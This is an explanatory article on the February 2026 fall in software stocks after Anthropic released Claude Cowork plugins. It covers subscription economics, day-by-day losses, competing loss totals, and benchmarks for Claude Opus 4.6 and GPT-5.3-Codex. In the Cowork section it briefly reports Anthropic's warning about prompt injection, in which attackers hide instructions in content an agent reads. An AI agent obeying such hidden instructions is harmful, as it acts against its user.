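# The February 2026 AI selloff in technology and software shares

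## Software subscriptions and the market before February 2026

The February 2026 AI selloff was a steep fall in software and technology shares in the first week of that month, as investors reacted to new tools from the AI company Anthropic that automate legal, sales and marketing work. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, put the loss at about a trillion dollars of market value (share price times number of shares). Little else fell with those shares. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, slipped 0.9% over the month, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026). Dhillon (2026), in *StarMine Spotlight (#006)*, found that analysts' forecasts of software earnings were at an all-time high in mid-February.

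### How a subscription company earns money

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that customers rent by subscription and use over the internet, instead of buying a copy to install. Many SaaS companies charge by the seat, which is a paid licence for one user. An employer that puts 500 salespeople on a system pays for 500 seats, and pays more as it hires.

Salesforce, whose programs keep track of a business's customers and sales, is one of the largest such companies. Its contracts typically run for 12 to 36 months, according to its annual report for the year to 31 January 2026 (Salesforce, 2026). It bills customers annually in advance and counts the money as revenue evenly over the contract. Subscriptions and support brought in 95% of its $41.5 billion revenue that year. Salesforce had invoiced about half of that revenue before the year began. At the year's end, it held signed contracts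 for another $72.4 billion and expected to count $35.1 billion of that as revenue within twelve months.

Subscriptions let software companies see their income further ahead than most businesses can. But because most revenue comes from contracts that customers signed earlier, a drop in new business takes time to show in the accounts. Salesforce lists this delay among its risk factors. A software company could report healthy revenue for several quarters after its customers had begun to look elsewhere.

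Customers may choose not to renew a subscription, or may renew it for fewer seats, so investors watch two ratios. Gross revenue retention is the share of last year's subscription revenue that remains after cancellations and cuts. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026), a brief from the consulting firm Bain, gives an average of around 90% or better, and Salesforce's attrition of about 8% implies roughly 92%. Net revenue retention also includes any additional revenue from the remaining customers, through extra seats, more expensive editions or higher prices. If a company's customers paid it $100 last year, and it loses $8 of that but the customers who stay spend $16 more, net retention is 108% and the company grows by 8% without any new customers.

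That 108% was the actual median for listed cloud-software companies at the end of January 2026, according to *Software is Dead...Again!* (2026), an issue of the weekly newsletter Clouded Judgement, whose author works at the investment firm Altimeter. Much of the extra spending comes from seats. At HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, seat upgrades supported net retention the most in 2025, and price rises of up to 5% at renewal also helped, according to MarketBeat's report on the company's earnings call.

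Customers stay partly because leaving is expensive. They have trained their staff on one system, moved their records into it and connected other programs to it. Salesforce lists this as an obstacle to its own growth, since companies that have put money and people into a rival's software may be unwilling to migrate. The same reluctance protects Salesforce from its rivals. ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT support and other internal work, reported that customers renewed 98% of the contracts due for renewal in the last quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat.

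Each additional seat also costs the supplier little. Salesforce runs one copy of an application for many customers and spreads the cost across them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to deliver its services, is 78%, compared with a median of 76% in Clouded Judgement's list. Most of Salesforce's spending goes to sales and marketing, which took 35% of revenue, and research, which took another 15%. This helps explain why its operating margin was 20%.

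Smaller companies have less left over after expenses. The median company in the newsletter's list made a slight operating loss and needed 36 months of gross profit from a new customer to recover the cost of winning that customer. Such a company loses money on a customer who leaves after two years, so the subscription model needs high retention to be profitable.

### Why investors paid high multiples

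Investors compare the prices of different companies using multiples, which divide a company's price by its yearly earnings, sales or cash flow. Salesforce bought back some of its shares in January 2026 at an average of $234.94, and it earned $7.80 a share in the year to the end of that month, so it was paying about 30 times earnings. Most published multiples are "forward" multiples, which use analysts' forecasts for the next twelve months. For companies with little or no profit, analysts usually add debt to market value, subtract cash, and divide the result by revenue.

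Investors long treated SaaS companies as "cash flow annuities", in Clouded Judgement's phrase. An analyst would forecast ten years of cash flow, discount each year's amount because money later is worth less than money now, and add a terminal value for everything from the eleventh year on. The simplest version of the sum assumes that cash flow grows at a steady rate *g* for ever and that investors require a return of *r*. Then

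value = next year's cash flow ÷ (*r* − *g*).

If investors require a 10% return, a cash flow that never grows is worth 10 times next year's amount. One that grows by 5% a year forever is worth 20 times, and one that grows by 7% is worth 33 times. Net retention above 100% was so valuable because small differences in lasting growth produce large differences in price, and it suggested that revenue from existing customers would keep growing.

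In the 5% case, about 63% of the value comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year. An investor who paid 20 times cash flow in 2025 was mostly paying for renewals in the second half of the 2030s and beyond. That price depends on two assumptions spelled out in Clouded Judgement: retention stays high and stable, and the company still has a business after year ten.

Neither assumption looked reckless for most of the past decade. Bain says investors favored software because its customers stayed, its sales held up better than most in recessions, and it produced cash. Low delivery costs added to its appeal.

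Two indexes measure the sector, and they can diverge. The S&P 500 Software and Services index (here, the software index) holds the 30 companies in the S&P 500 whose main business is software or related services. Microsoft alone makes up about 55% of its weight, by Dhillon's figures, so a fall in Microsoft's shares can pull the index down even when the other 29 companies' shares rise. The second, tracked by the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector fund (IGV), is an S&P index of North American software companies and a few media and services firms. *The Software Crash In Numbers* (Cingari, 2026) counted about 110 constituents, which makes IGV the better guide to how a broad range of software companies is doing.

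### From the October peak to the end of the year

The software index peaked in late October 2025 at 32.6 times forward earnings. The S&P 500 traded at 23.1 times on 29 October, according to FactSet, so investors were paying about 40% more for each dollar of expected earnings from software companies than from the S&P 500. Advisor Perspectives' *Why Is the S&P 500's Next Big Target So Elusive?* (2026) attributes the high prices to a belief that software companies would be among the winners from AI, and calls valuations at the end of 2025 stretched.

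That was true of the index, but much less so of the typical SaaS company. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* shows the median multiple of past-year revenue falling from 7.4 in 2023 to 6.9 at the end of 2024 and 5 at the end of 2025. *As the world follows every whisper & rumor from AI* (Tunguz, 2025), a venture investor's post from the week of the peak, gives a similar multiple of 5.5, but it uses a different basket of companies and shows multiples staying in a narrow band since 2022. Salesforce's shareholders had done badly for longer. An investment of $100 in its shares at the end of January 2021 was worth $94 five years later, including dividends, compared with $187 for the S&P 500.

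Slower growth accounts for a good part of this. Tunguz's median company was growing by 13.7% a year, and he said public SaaS companies had matured. Salesforce's revenue rose 10% in its latest year, but would have risen only about 8.5% without Informatica, a data-management company it bought in November 2025. Bain traces the sector's slowdown to net revenue retention, which stalled as most potential users of the core products already had them, leaving less growth to come from added seats. Bain also found buyers shifting their attention and budgets from ordinary software to AI tools, so software companies were already losing some sales to AI before any AI product had replaced theirs.

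Clouded Judgement's *Strong Q2 Earnings* (2025) called the second quarter of 2025 arguably the best for cloud software in three years, with new recurring revenue growing at its fastest annual rate in five years. Growth did not return to the rates of earlier years, and the newsletter's median growth rate was down to 13% by January. But the strong quarter is evidence against the claim that the business was already failing when the selling began.

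Some investors were nevertheless betting on a fall. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so the proportion of a sector's shares out on loan is a rough measure of pessimism. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) found that this proportion had been rising among North American software companies since September 2025, before the index peaked.

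### AI agents and the January fall

In January, investors came to fear AI agents, which are AI systems that use files, programs and other tools to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent can open files, build a spreadsheet and save it, whereas a chatbot answers questions about the spreadsheet. Anthropic released an agent for office work, Claude Cowork, on 12 January. The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026) lists uses such as turning screenshots into spreadsheets, writing reports from notes and organizing data on the user's computer. Plugins can give Cowork instructions and connections for one kind of work, such as legal review. If agents do work that employees used to do inside a software product, the employer may need fewer seats.

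Software companies sold their own AI agents, but these were still a small business. Salesforce's Agentforce had annualized revenue of $800 million, up 169%, but that was about 2% of the company's total.

In roughly the week after Cowork's release, Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, lost 16% of its value, and Adobe and Salesforce lost more than 11% each. A basket of SaaS shares tracked by the bank Morgan Stanley was by then down 15% for the year, after falling 11% in 2025. It traded at 18 times forward earnings, its lowest on record, against a ten-year average above 55. That average needs some caution because many of these companies earned very little for much of the decade, and dividing a price by a tiny profit gives a huge multiple. Even so, 18 is slightly below the ten-year average for the S&P 500, which FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) puts at 18.8, so the premium for subscription revenue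 had gone, at least in this basket. Jordan Klein, a technology specialist at Mizuho Securities, told clients that many professional investors saw "no reasons to own software" however cheap it became.

Good results did little to help software shares. On 28 January ServiceNow (2026) reported quarterly subscription revenue up 21% and $28.2 billion of future revenue under contract. Its shares dropped 10% the next day. The software fund IGV lost 5.4% in the same session, its worst day since the tariff scare of April 2025, and stood about 22% below its recent high, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*. The S&P North American software index finished January 15% lower, its worst month since 2008.

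The median company in Clouded Judgement's list traded at 5.1 times next year's revenue in mid-September (*The AI Shift*, 2025), 4.7 times on 2 January (*Authority Is the AI Bottleneck*, 2026) and 4.1 times by 30 January. More than half of the decline came in the last four weeks. By 30 January the median was 18.9 times free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), below the previous ten-year low of about 26.

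Revenue multiples had last been that low in 2016. On 5 February, the worst day of that year's slump, LinkedIn fell 43% and the analytics company Tableau fell 49% after weak forecasts (Tunguz, 2026). The selling reversed within weeks. Tunguz argues that investors at the time doubted how fast the companies would grow, but not that businesses would keep buying their products.

Relative to expected growth, software stocks were still more expensive at the end of January than in the late 2010s. The newsletter also divides each company's revenue multiple by its forecast growth rate, and the median was 0.35, compared with an average of 0.28 before the pandemic.

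## The selling day by day and how the losses were counted

### 28 January to 6 February

The software index fell for seven straight trading days starting on Wednesday 28 January. Microsoft and ServiceNow reported results that evening. On Thursday the index fell 8.7% during trading to a nine-month low, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over* (2026). Microsoft had announced record spending on AI and slower growth in its cloud business, and its shares closed 10% lower, reducing its market value by $357 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) ranks that as the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history.

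Microsoft accounted for most of Thursday's fall in the index. The company makes up about 55% of the index, so a 12.1% fall in its shares during the day accounted for nearly 7 of the 8.7 percentage points the index lost. Anthropic's plugins played no part, because Anthropic did not release them until Friday 30 January, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

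The plugins set off selling on Tuesday 3 February, first among legal and data publishers in London and by the afternoon across most US software shares. Randewich and Dikshit (2026), in *Wall Street ends sharply down as traders fret about AI disruption*, reported that the software index closed down 3.8%, its fifth loss in a row. Reinicke, Easton and Ren, in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*, reported larger falls of 4.6% for the fund IGV and 6% for a group of software shares tracked by Goldman Sachs. Much of the gap is due to Microsoft, which fell by only about 3% that day. The other 29 companies in the software index must have fallen by about 5% on average, so the software selloff was broader than on 29 January, although the index fell by less. More shares in the S&P 500 still rose than fell.

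The episode got its popular name the same day. "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse,'" Jeffrey Favuzza, on the share-trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg for its story *‘Get Me Out’*. The story includes prices from before the New York market opened, so the desk was evidently using the word before most of Tuesday's selling. Favuzza had been asking clients how low prices would have to go before they bought, and had not heard a confident answer.

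On Wednesday the index lost another 0.73%, its sixth straight fall. That left it down nearly 13% in six sessions and 26% from its October peak, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Tuesday's and Wednesday's losses compound to about 4.5%, so roughly two-thirds of the six-day decline came before Tuesday, the day most accounts treat as the start. Investors had been quick to buy fallen shares in earlier technology slumps, but Reuters' *Dip-buyers go missing as software selloff slams stocks* (2026) found few doing so this time.

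The selling worsened on Thursday 5 February, after Alphabet announced much higher AI spending the evening before. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 1.59% to its lowest close since November, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. The software index fell 4.6%. Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters that this left it about 21% below its average over the previous 200 days, the widest such gap since June 2022. A fund manager they interviewed described a "sell-everything mindset".

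Some traders take a fall that steep as a sign that a bounce is near. They use the relative strength index, which compares the size of recent gains and losses on a scale from 0 to 100, and treat a reading under 30 as oversold. IGV's reading fell to 15 on Thursday, the lowest in almost 15 years, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Software shares rebounded about 2% on Friday, roughly in line with the S&P 500, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed above 50,000 for the first time, according to The National's *Dow hits 50,000 for first time as Wall Street rebounds* (2026). The software index was still heading for a weekly loss of around 8%, its worst since March 2020, Randewich and Kashyap reported that afternoon in *US STOCKS-Dow hits 50,000, Nvidia soars as traders focus on AI spending*.

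Few traders acted as though the selloff was over. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) reported that option prices implied nearly as much movement in IGV over the next 30 days as they had at Thursday's peak. Short sales equaled 19% of the fund's available shares, close to a record. Software stocks had trailed the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points over three months. The gap had exceeded 25 points in the dot-com crash of 2000–2001, when the underperformance lasted a long time.

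### The rest of February

Software prices steadied unevenly in the second week of February. IGV dropped 3% on 11 February, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *SaaSpocalypse… or Just the Next Phase of Software?* (2026). Software shares fell again the next day, when the S&P 500 lost 1.6% and the Nasdaq 2%. *Tech, software rout drags Wall Street lower* (Dikshit and Agarwal, 2026) reported that the selling had by then spread to wealth managers and transport companies. According to the broker E*TRADE (2026), the S&P 500's software companies still finished that week 0.1% higher, while the index's IT services companies lost 9.7%.

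The next sharp drop came on Monday 23 February, when IGV fell by about 4.8% and the S&P 500 by 1%. The software index touched a ten-month low and had lost 25% since Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork on 12 January.

Several pieces of news arrived together. The research firm Citrini had published a scenario for 2028 in which AI causes mass layoffs and unemployment reaches 10.2%. Anthropic said its programming tool, Claude Code, could help modernize software written in COBOL, an old language used on IBM's large computers. IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their steepest daily drop since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). Nazareth's *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles* noted that investors were also reacting to a new 15% US tariff on imports. The day's losses therefore cannot all be attributed to AI.

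On Tuesday Anthropic announced plugins that connect to other companies' products instead of bypassing them, and shares in several of its partners rose. Salesforce, which owns the partner Slack, gained 4%. The software index rose 1.3% and IGV 1.9%, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WMBD (2026). IGV had recovered less than half of Monday's loss, and the software index was still down 23% for the year. The S&P 500 had recovered all of Monday's loss by Wednesday (Choe, 2026, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon*).

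Technology shares fell again on Friday 27 February, the last trading day of the month. The Dow still rose 0.2% in February, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, rose 0.7%, according to S&P Global.

### The largest software companies

Intuit had the worst start to the year of any company in the S&P 500. It fell 11% on 3 February, and by late February it was down 42% for 2026, according to Dow Jones' *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* (2026). Workday, which sells software for managing staff, was down 38%.

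Salesforce fell about 7% on 3 February and another 4.7% on 5 February. Lee and Salve (2026), in *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*, put its loss for the year at 26% after the 3 February fall, and ServiceNow's at 28%. ServiceNow lost another 7.6% on 5 February, taking its decline since 29 October to more than 40%. Atlassian, whose products help teams plan and track projects, was down 12.6% at one point on 29 January and fell about 8% on 3 February. Adobe dropped 3.9% during trading on 29 January and lost about 7% on 3 February.

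### How each total was counted

News reports put the losses at anywhere from $285 billion to $2 trillion. The totals differ because they cover different companies and dates. Each one measures the fall in the companies' combined market value, not the amount of money investors withdrew, so it includes losses on shares that investors kept.

The smallest figure, $285 billion, covers only 3 February. Reinicke and colleagues at Bloomberg gave it for shares in software, financial services and asset management, so it includes firms that lend to software companies or own them. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* attaches the figure to the software index, which cannot be right. A 3.8% fall would equal $285 billion only if the index had been worth $7.5 trillion, and Reuters' figures imply it was worth about $5.8 trillion that morning. The index's own loss that day was closer to $220 billion. In *AI Disruption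 Fears Roil Software Industry, and the Stock Market*, Wirz and Pitcher gave a similar total of $291 billion for the same day, but they counted the 138 companies in a State Street software fund, and did so before the market closed.

The next two totals are from Reuters and cover the software index from 28 January. The first, $830 billion, runs to the close on 4 February, though the story's headline said $1 trillion. If $830 billion was about 13% of the index, its companies were worth roughly $6.4 trillion at the start and $5.6 trillion after six sessions. A further 4.6% fall on 5 February would take off about $255 billion, bringing the seven-session loss to nearly $1.1 trillion, which Reuters gave as "about $1 trillion". Earlier on 5 February, Singh reported in *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption* that the index was on course to lose just over $950 billion.

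Ford and Reinicke of Bloomberg also reported a loss of almost $1 trillion, in a story published before trading began on 5 February. They added up the losses of companies in IGV over seven days. IGV holds far more companies than the software index, so its total could approach $1 trillion a day earlier.

The $2 trillion figure comes from JPMorgan strategists and measures the loss "from the peak". Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, quotes them correctly but wrongly says that the whole amount disappeared in the first week of February. Reuters valued the index at $5.6 trillion on 4 February after a 26% fall, so it had been worth about $7.5 trillion in October. More than half of that nearly $2 trillion loss came before 28 January. JPMorgan also gave a 34% fall over twelve months. Henry Allen of Deutsche Bank, quoted by Fortune (2026) on 6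 February, calculated a smaller drop of nearly 30% from the October peak, so the two banks were probably not measuring quite the same shares.

| Loss | Calculated or reported by | Companies counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $285 billion | Bloomberg (Reinicke and colleagues) | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February |
| $291 billion | Wall Street Journal (Wirz and Pitcher) | 138 in a State Street software fund | 3 February, to late afternoon |
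| About $830 billion | Reuters | Software index | 28 January to 4 February |
| About $1 trillion | Reuters (Singh and Ahmed) | Software index | 28 January to 5 February |
| Almost $1 trillion | Bloomberg (Ford and Reinicke) | Companies in IGV | Seven days, reported early on 5 February |
| $1.6 trillion | Wall Street Journal (Dow Jones) | About 140 in the State Street fund | 1 January to late February |
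| About $2 trillion | JPMorgan, quoted by Edwards | S&P 500 software companies | Earlier peak to early February |

These totals cannot be added together, because the longer periods contain the shorter ones. The $2 trillion includes most or all of the $1 trillion, which includes the whole $830 billion. The $830 billion includes the software part of the $285 billion. Adding all four gives $4.1 trillion, more than half of the index's value at its October peak, but the index had fallen by less than a third from that peak.

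### The overlap with Big Tech's losses

A separate estimate, of a loss of about $900 billion, circulated in the same week. The Financial Times calculated it for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, from each company's latest results to 6 February. The Irish Times published the report as *Big Tech’s ‘breathtaking’ $660bn spending spree reignites AI bubble fears* (2026). The usual explanation for this loss was doubt about the companies' spending plans, not competition from AI agents. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* gives a loss of $950 billion for a group that also includes Meta.

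Microsoft had the largest loss in both the Big Tech group and the software index. It lost $357 billion on 29 January, or 10% of its value, which implies it had been worth about $3.6 trillion. By 6 February it had fallen 18% since its results, or roughly $640 billion. That is about 70% of the Big Tech figure and around 60% of the software index's loss from 28 January to 5 February.

Adding $900 billion to $1 trillion would therefore count Microsoft's $640 billion twice. With Microsoft counted once, the combined loss was about $1.3 trillion. The other 29 companies in the software index together lost roughly $400 billion. These are estimates from rounded percentages, and the end dates differ by some hours, but no plausible rounding would change the totals much.

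The $1 trillion loss cannot all be attributed to Anthropic's plugins, because it includes $357 billion that Microsoft's shareholders lost the day before the plugins came out. Later totals also include Microsoft. By mid-February, Big Tech's loss had grown to nearly $1.5 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Microsoft is part of that figure and of the $1.6 trillion for the State Street fund.

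## Claude Cowork plugins, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic's plugins extended Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. On 5 February, while software shares were still falling, Anthropic released a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The plugins and both models could do some of the work that people did with commercial software, but none was close to a full substitute for a product like Salesforce.

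### Claude Cowork

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), customers had started using Claude Code for much more than programming, so the company put the same agent into a desktop app for non-programmers. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) writes that he had long considered Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. It could do almost anything on a computer that typed commands can do, but only for people who knew how to use it.

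A Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder and describes a task. Claude makes a plan, works through it and reports on its progress. The user can queue more tasks in the meantime. Claude can read, change and create files in the folder and use other services the user has connected. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the rest of the user's system.

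Claude asks before it takes any significant action, but Anthropic warned that Claude might still delete files if it misread an instruction. The company also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads. It said agent safety was still under development.

Cowork was a research preview, an early version released for testing. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it at first, and described it as a possible threat to dozens of startups. Anthropic opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 16 January and to business plans a week later. The Windows version came out on 10 February, so Cowork ran only on Macs during the worst week of the selloff.

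### What a plugin contains

Anthropic's own staff had built and used the 11 plugins released on 30 January. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists four possible components of a plugin. Skills are written instructions for a kind of work, which Claude consults when they are relevant. Commands start a set task when the user types them. Connectors link Claude to other programs, and sub-agents take on parts of a larger job.

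Ten of the plugins covered sales, finance, legal work, marketing, customer support, data analysis, product management, biology research, company-wide search and personal productivity. The eleventh helped users write more plugins. The sales plugin could connect Claude to a customer database such as Salesforce's, so it used that database rather than replacing it.

Plugins had already been available in Claude Code for some time. Piccolella, an Anthropic employee quoted in *Anthropic brings agentic plugins to Cowork*, described the launch as "just bringing them to Cowork" in a friendlier form. Each plugin was saved on one user's machine, but Anthropic promised that better tools for sharing plugins across a company would arrive in the following weeks.

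### The legal plugin step by step

The legal plugin is for in-house legal teams, the lawyers a company employs to handle its own contracts and compliance. Its five commands review contracts, sort incoming non-disclosure agreements by how much attention they need, check what agreements already exist with a supplier, prepare briefings, and draft replies to routine inquiries.

The team first writes a playbook, a text file listing the contract terms the company prefers, those it will accept and those that need a senior lawyer. In the sample playbook in Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the preferred cap on each side's liability is 12 months of fees. A cap of 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and any contract with unlimited liability goes to someone more senior.

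A contract review then has eight steps, set out in Anthropic's *review-contract*:

1. The user uploads the contract, pastes in its text or gives a link to it.
2. Claude asks which side the user is on, when the deal has to close, what the main concerns are and what the business background is.
3. Claude looks for the playbook. If it finds none, it offers to help write one or to judge the contract by general commercial standards, and it labels the review accordingly.
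4. Claude reads the whole contract before commenting, because one clause can offset another. It then checks at least 12 types of clause, from liability and data protection to payment terms.
5. Claude marks each clause green (acceptable), yellow (negotiate) or red (escalate).
6. For every yellow or red clause, Claude drafts replacement wording, a reason to give the other side and a priority. Yellow clauses also get a fallback position.
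7. Claude summarizes the overall risk, the three most important issues and a negotiating strategy.
8. If the company has connected its contract-management system, Claude recommends who should approve the contract.

Suppose a customer whose playbook calls for a 12-month liability cap is reviewing a supplier's contract. An 18-month cap is better for the customer, so Claude marks it green. Claude marks a 6-month cap yellow and drafts wording to raise it. If the contract has no limitation of liability, Claude marks the issue red, and it goes to a senior lawyer.

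The plugin came with connections to Slack, Box, Egnyte, Atlassian and Microsoft 365, where a legal team may keep its messages, documents and task lists. Several of these products belong to companies whose shares fell in the selloff, and the plugin works best when customers keep paying for those products. Without a connection, Claude notes what is missing and suggests a manual check.

Anthropic said that the plugin does not give legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis before anyone relies on it. Its sample positions reflect US law, specifically the law of Delaware, New York and California, so teams elsewhere have to rewrite the playbook first. The plugin also came without a database of court decisions, which is one reason to accept the judgment in Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* that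 it threatened Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal work more than its legal database.

The need for a lawyer's review protects lawyers more than it protects software companies. A legal department that buys contract-review software from an established supplier already has to check the results, so switching to Claude would not add that step.

It was less clear whether switching would save money. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool*, Sheena Ferrari, who used to run legal operations at Fitbit, Zendesk and Snap, said the plugin took serious technical know-how to set up. Another interviewee, Allen, said some existing legal products offered little beyond prompts for AI models, and that customers "pay a lot of money" for them.

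### Claude Opus 4.6

How well a plugin works depends mostly on the model that follows its instructions. Opus 4.6 could take in up to a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 English words, enough for a large set of contracts or company filings. Anthropic offered this context length in beta, only on its developer platform, and charged more for requests above 200,000 tokens. An input of a full million tokens cost $10.

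A model may accept a long document but fail to find details in it. Anthropic tested this with MRCR v2, in which the model must find a particular item among several near-identical requests scattered through a very long text, such as the fourth poem on a given subject. Opus 4.6 scored 76% at around a million tokens, against 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 did much worse when it had to trace connections through a text of that length. It scored about 40% on one such test, which involves finding every point a set number of steps from a given point in a large network, according to Anthropic's system card (its technical report on the model).

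Opus 4.6 also came with features for longer jobs. When a conversation neared the context limit, the model could summarize the older parts and continue, a feature Anthropic calls compaction. In Claude Code, users could set up a team of agents that divided a job and worked in parallel. Anthropic also improved its Excel add-in and released one for PowerPoint, which Fortune (2026) called a direct challenge to Microsoft's Copilot.

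### GPT-5.3-Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also began as a programming tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented the new version as able to do nearly anything professionals do on a computer, including making slide decks and spreadsheets. It ran 25% faster than the previous version, and users could question or redirect it mid-task without making it lose track.

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff had used early versions to find faults in the training run, manage the model's release and interpret test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) described headlines saying that Codex "built itself" as overstated, since some other software firms were already using AI for similar work.

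Paid ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-5.3-Codex at launch, but other companies could not yet build it into their products because OpenAI had not opened API access. Opus 4.6 was available to those companies from the day it was released.

### What the tests measured

The two companies released their models on the same day, so neither compared its model with the other's. They also chose mostly different tests, so only a few tests have scores for both models.

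| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Solve 500 real programming problems | 80.8% | Not given |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve harder problems in four programming languages | Not given | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete 89 tasks using typed commands | 65.4% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld (OpenAI used OSWorld-Verified) | Operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen | 72.7% | 64.7% |
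| MCP-Atlas | Complete tasks using connected tools | 59.5% | Not given |
| GDPval | Produce office work as good as a professional's | Not given | 70.9% |
| GDPval-AA | Produce better office work than other models | 144 points ahead of GPT-5.2 | Not given |
| Finance Agent | Answer questions from US company filings | 60.7% | Not given |
| BigLaw Bench | Complete litigation and deal tasks | 90.2% | Not given |

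The new models improved unevenly on coding. Opus 4.6 did no better than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.3-Codex gained less than half a point on SWE-Bench Pro. Both improved on Terminal-Bench, where OpenAI's model appears to lead by 12 points. Part of that lead probably comes from the program that passes the model's commands to the computer. In Anthropic's own tests, the previous Codex model scored 57.5% with a standard program and 64.7% with OpenAI's.

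Software suppliers also do more than write code; they have to keep their products running. Anthropic tested a related skill by giving Opus 4.6 records from 335 real software failures. The model fully identified the cause in 117 cases (35%).

The largest jump was in operating a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 38.2% for the previous version. People score about 72%, and Opus 4.6 was at about that level if the two versions of the test are equally hard. MCP-Atlas is closer to how plugins work because it uses the same kind of connection to outside tools. Opus 4.6 failed about four in ten MCP-Atlas tasks, and at its highest effort setting it did slightly worse than Opus 4.5.

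The two office-work tests make different comparisons. In GDPval, graders compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.3-Codex won or tied 70.9% of the time, the same as GPT-5.2. GDPval-AA uses 220 of the same tasks but compares models only with one another, not with professionals. Opus 4.6's 144-point lead over GPT-5.2 means that graders would prefer its work about 70% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs GDPval-AA, noted that Opus 4.6 was expensive to run.

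Opus 4.6 had the best score to date on the Finance Agent benchmark but got about 39% of the questions wrong. Anthropic also built its own test from about 50 tasks that analysts do, most of them involving spreadsheets. Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 on that test by more than 23 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). No outside party had checked the test, and Anthropic cautioned that the model's output might need human review before use. The test may understate the model's usefulness, because it grades a single attempt and most analysts ask for corrections.

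BigLaw Bench belongs to Harvey (2026), a legal-software company that builds on Claude and other models. Opus 4.6 averaged 90.2% with partial credit for partly correct work, but only 40% of its answers were perfect. A later test based on Harvey's tasks counts an answer only if it meets every requirement. When Artificial Analysis launched its version of that test, the newer Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 14.2%. The tasks are different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the strict rule is closer to what a client expects of a finished legal document.

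All these tests grade a model's output on a defined task. A commercial product also stores a company's records for years, controls who may see or change them and lets hundreds of employees work on them together. A high score on GDPval or BigLaw Bench is good evidence that a model can do work people now do inside such a product, but weak evidence that a customer could stop paying for the product.

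By December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were long out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists four newer Opus models, up to Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had raised the GDPval score to 83%.

### Why a few text files worried investors

The plugins contained very little software. Anthropic's *Knowledge Work Plugins* describes them as text and settings files with "no code, no infrastructure, no build steps", and as "generic starting points" for customers to adapt. The contract-review instructions, reproduced in Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill*, take up 10.6 kilobytes, or a few pages. In *The Most Valuable Code Ever*, the newsletter writer xoself counted 2,791 lines in the whole legal plugin and divided a $300 billion market loss by that number to get $107.5 million a line.

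That sum makes the reaction look absurd because it leaves out the model's abilities. The files are short because Claude can already read a contract and draft a clause, so they only have to specify what the company wants. If a few pages of instructions are enough to produce a usable contract review, a supplier whose product is mainly instructions for someone else's model has little protection from competition. Allen's remark about "glorified prompts" suggests that some legal-software companies were selling such products.

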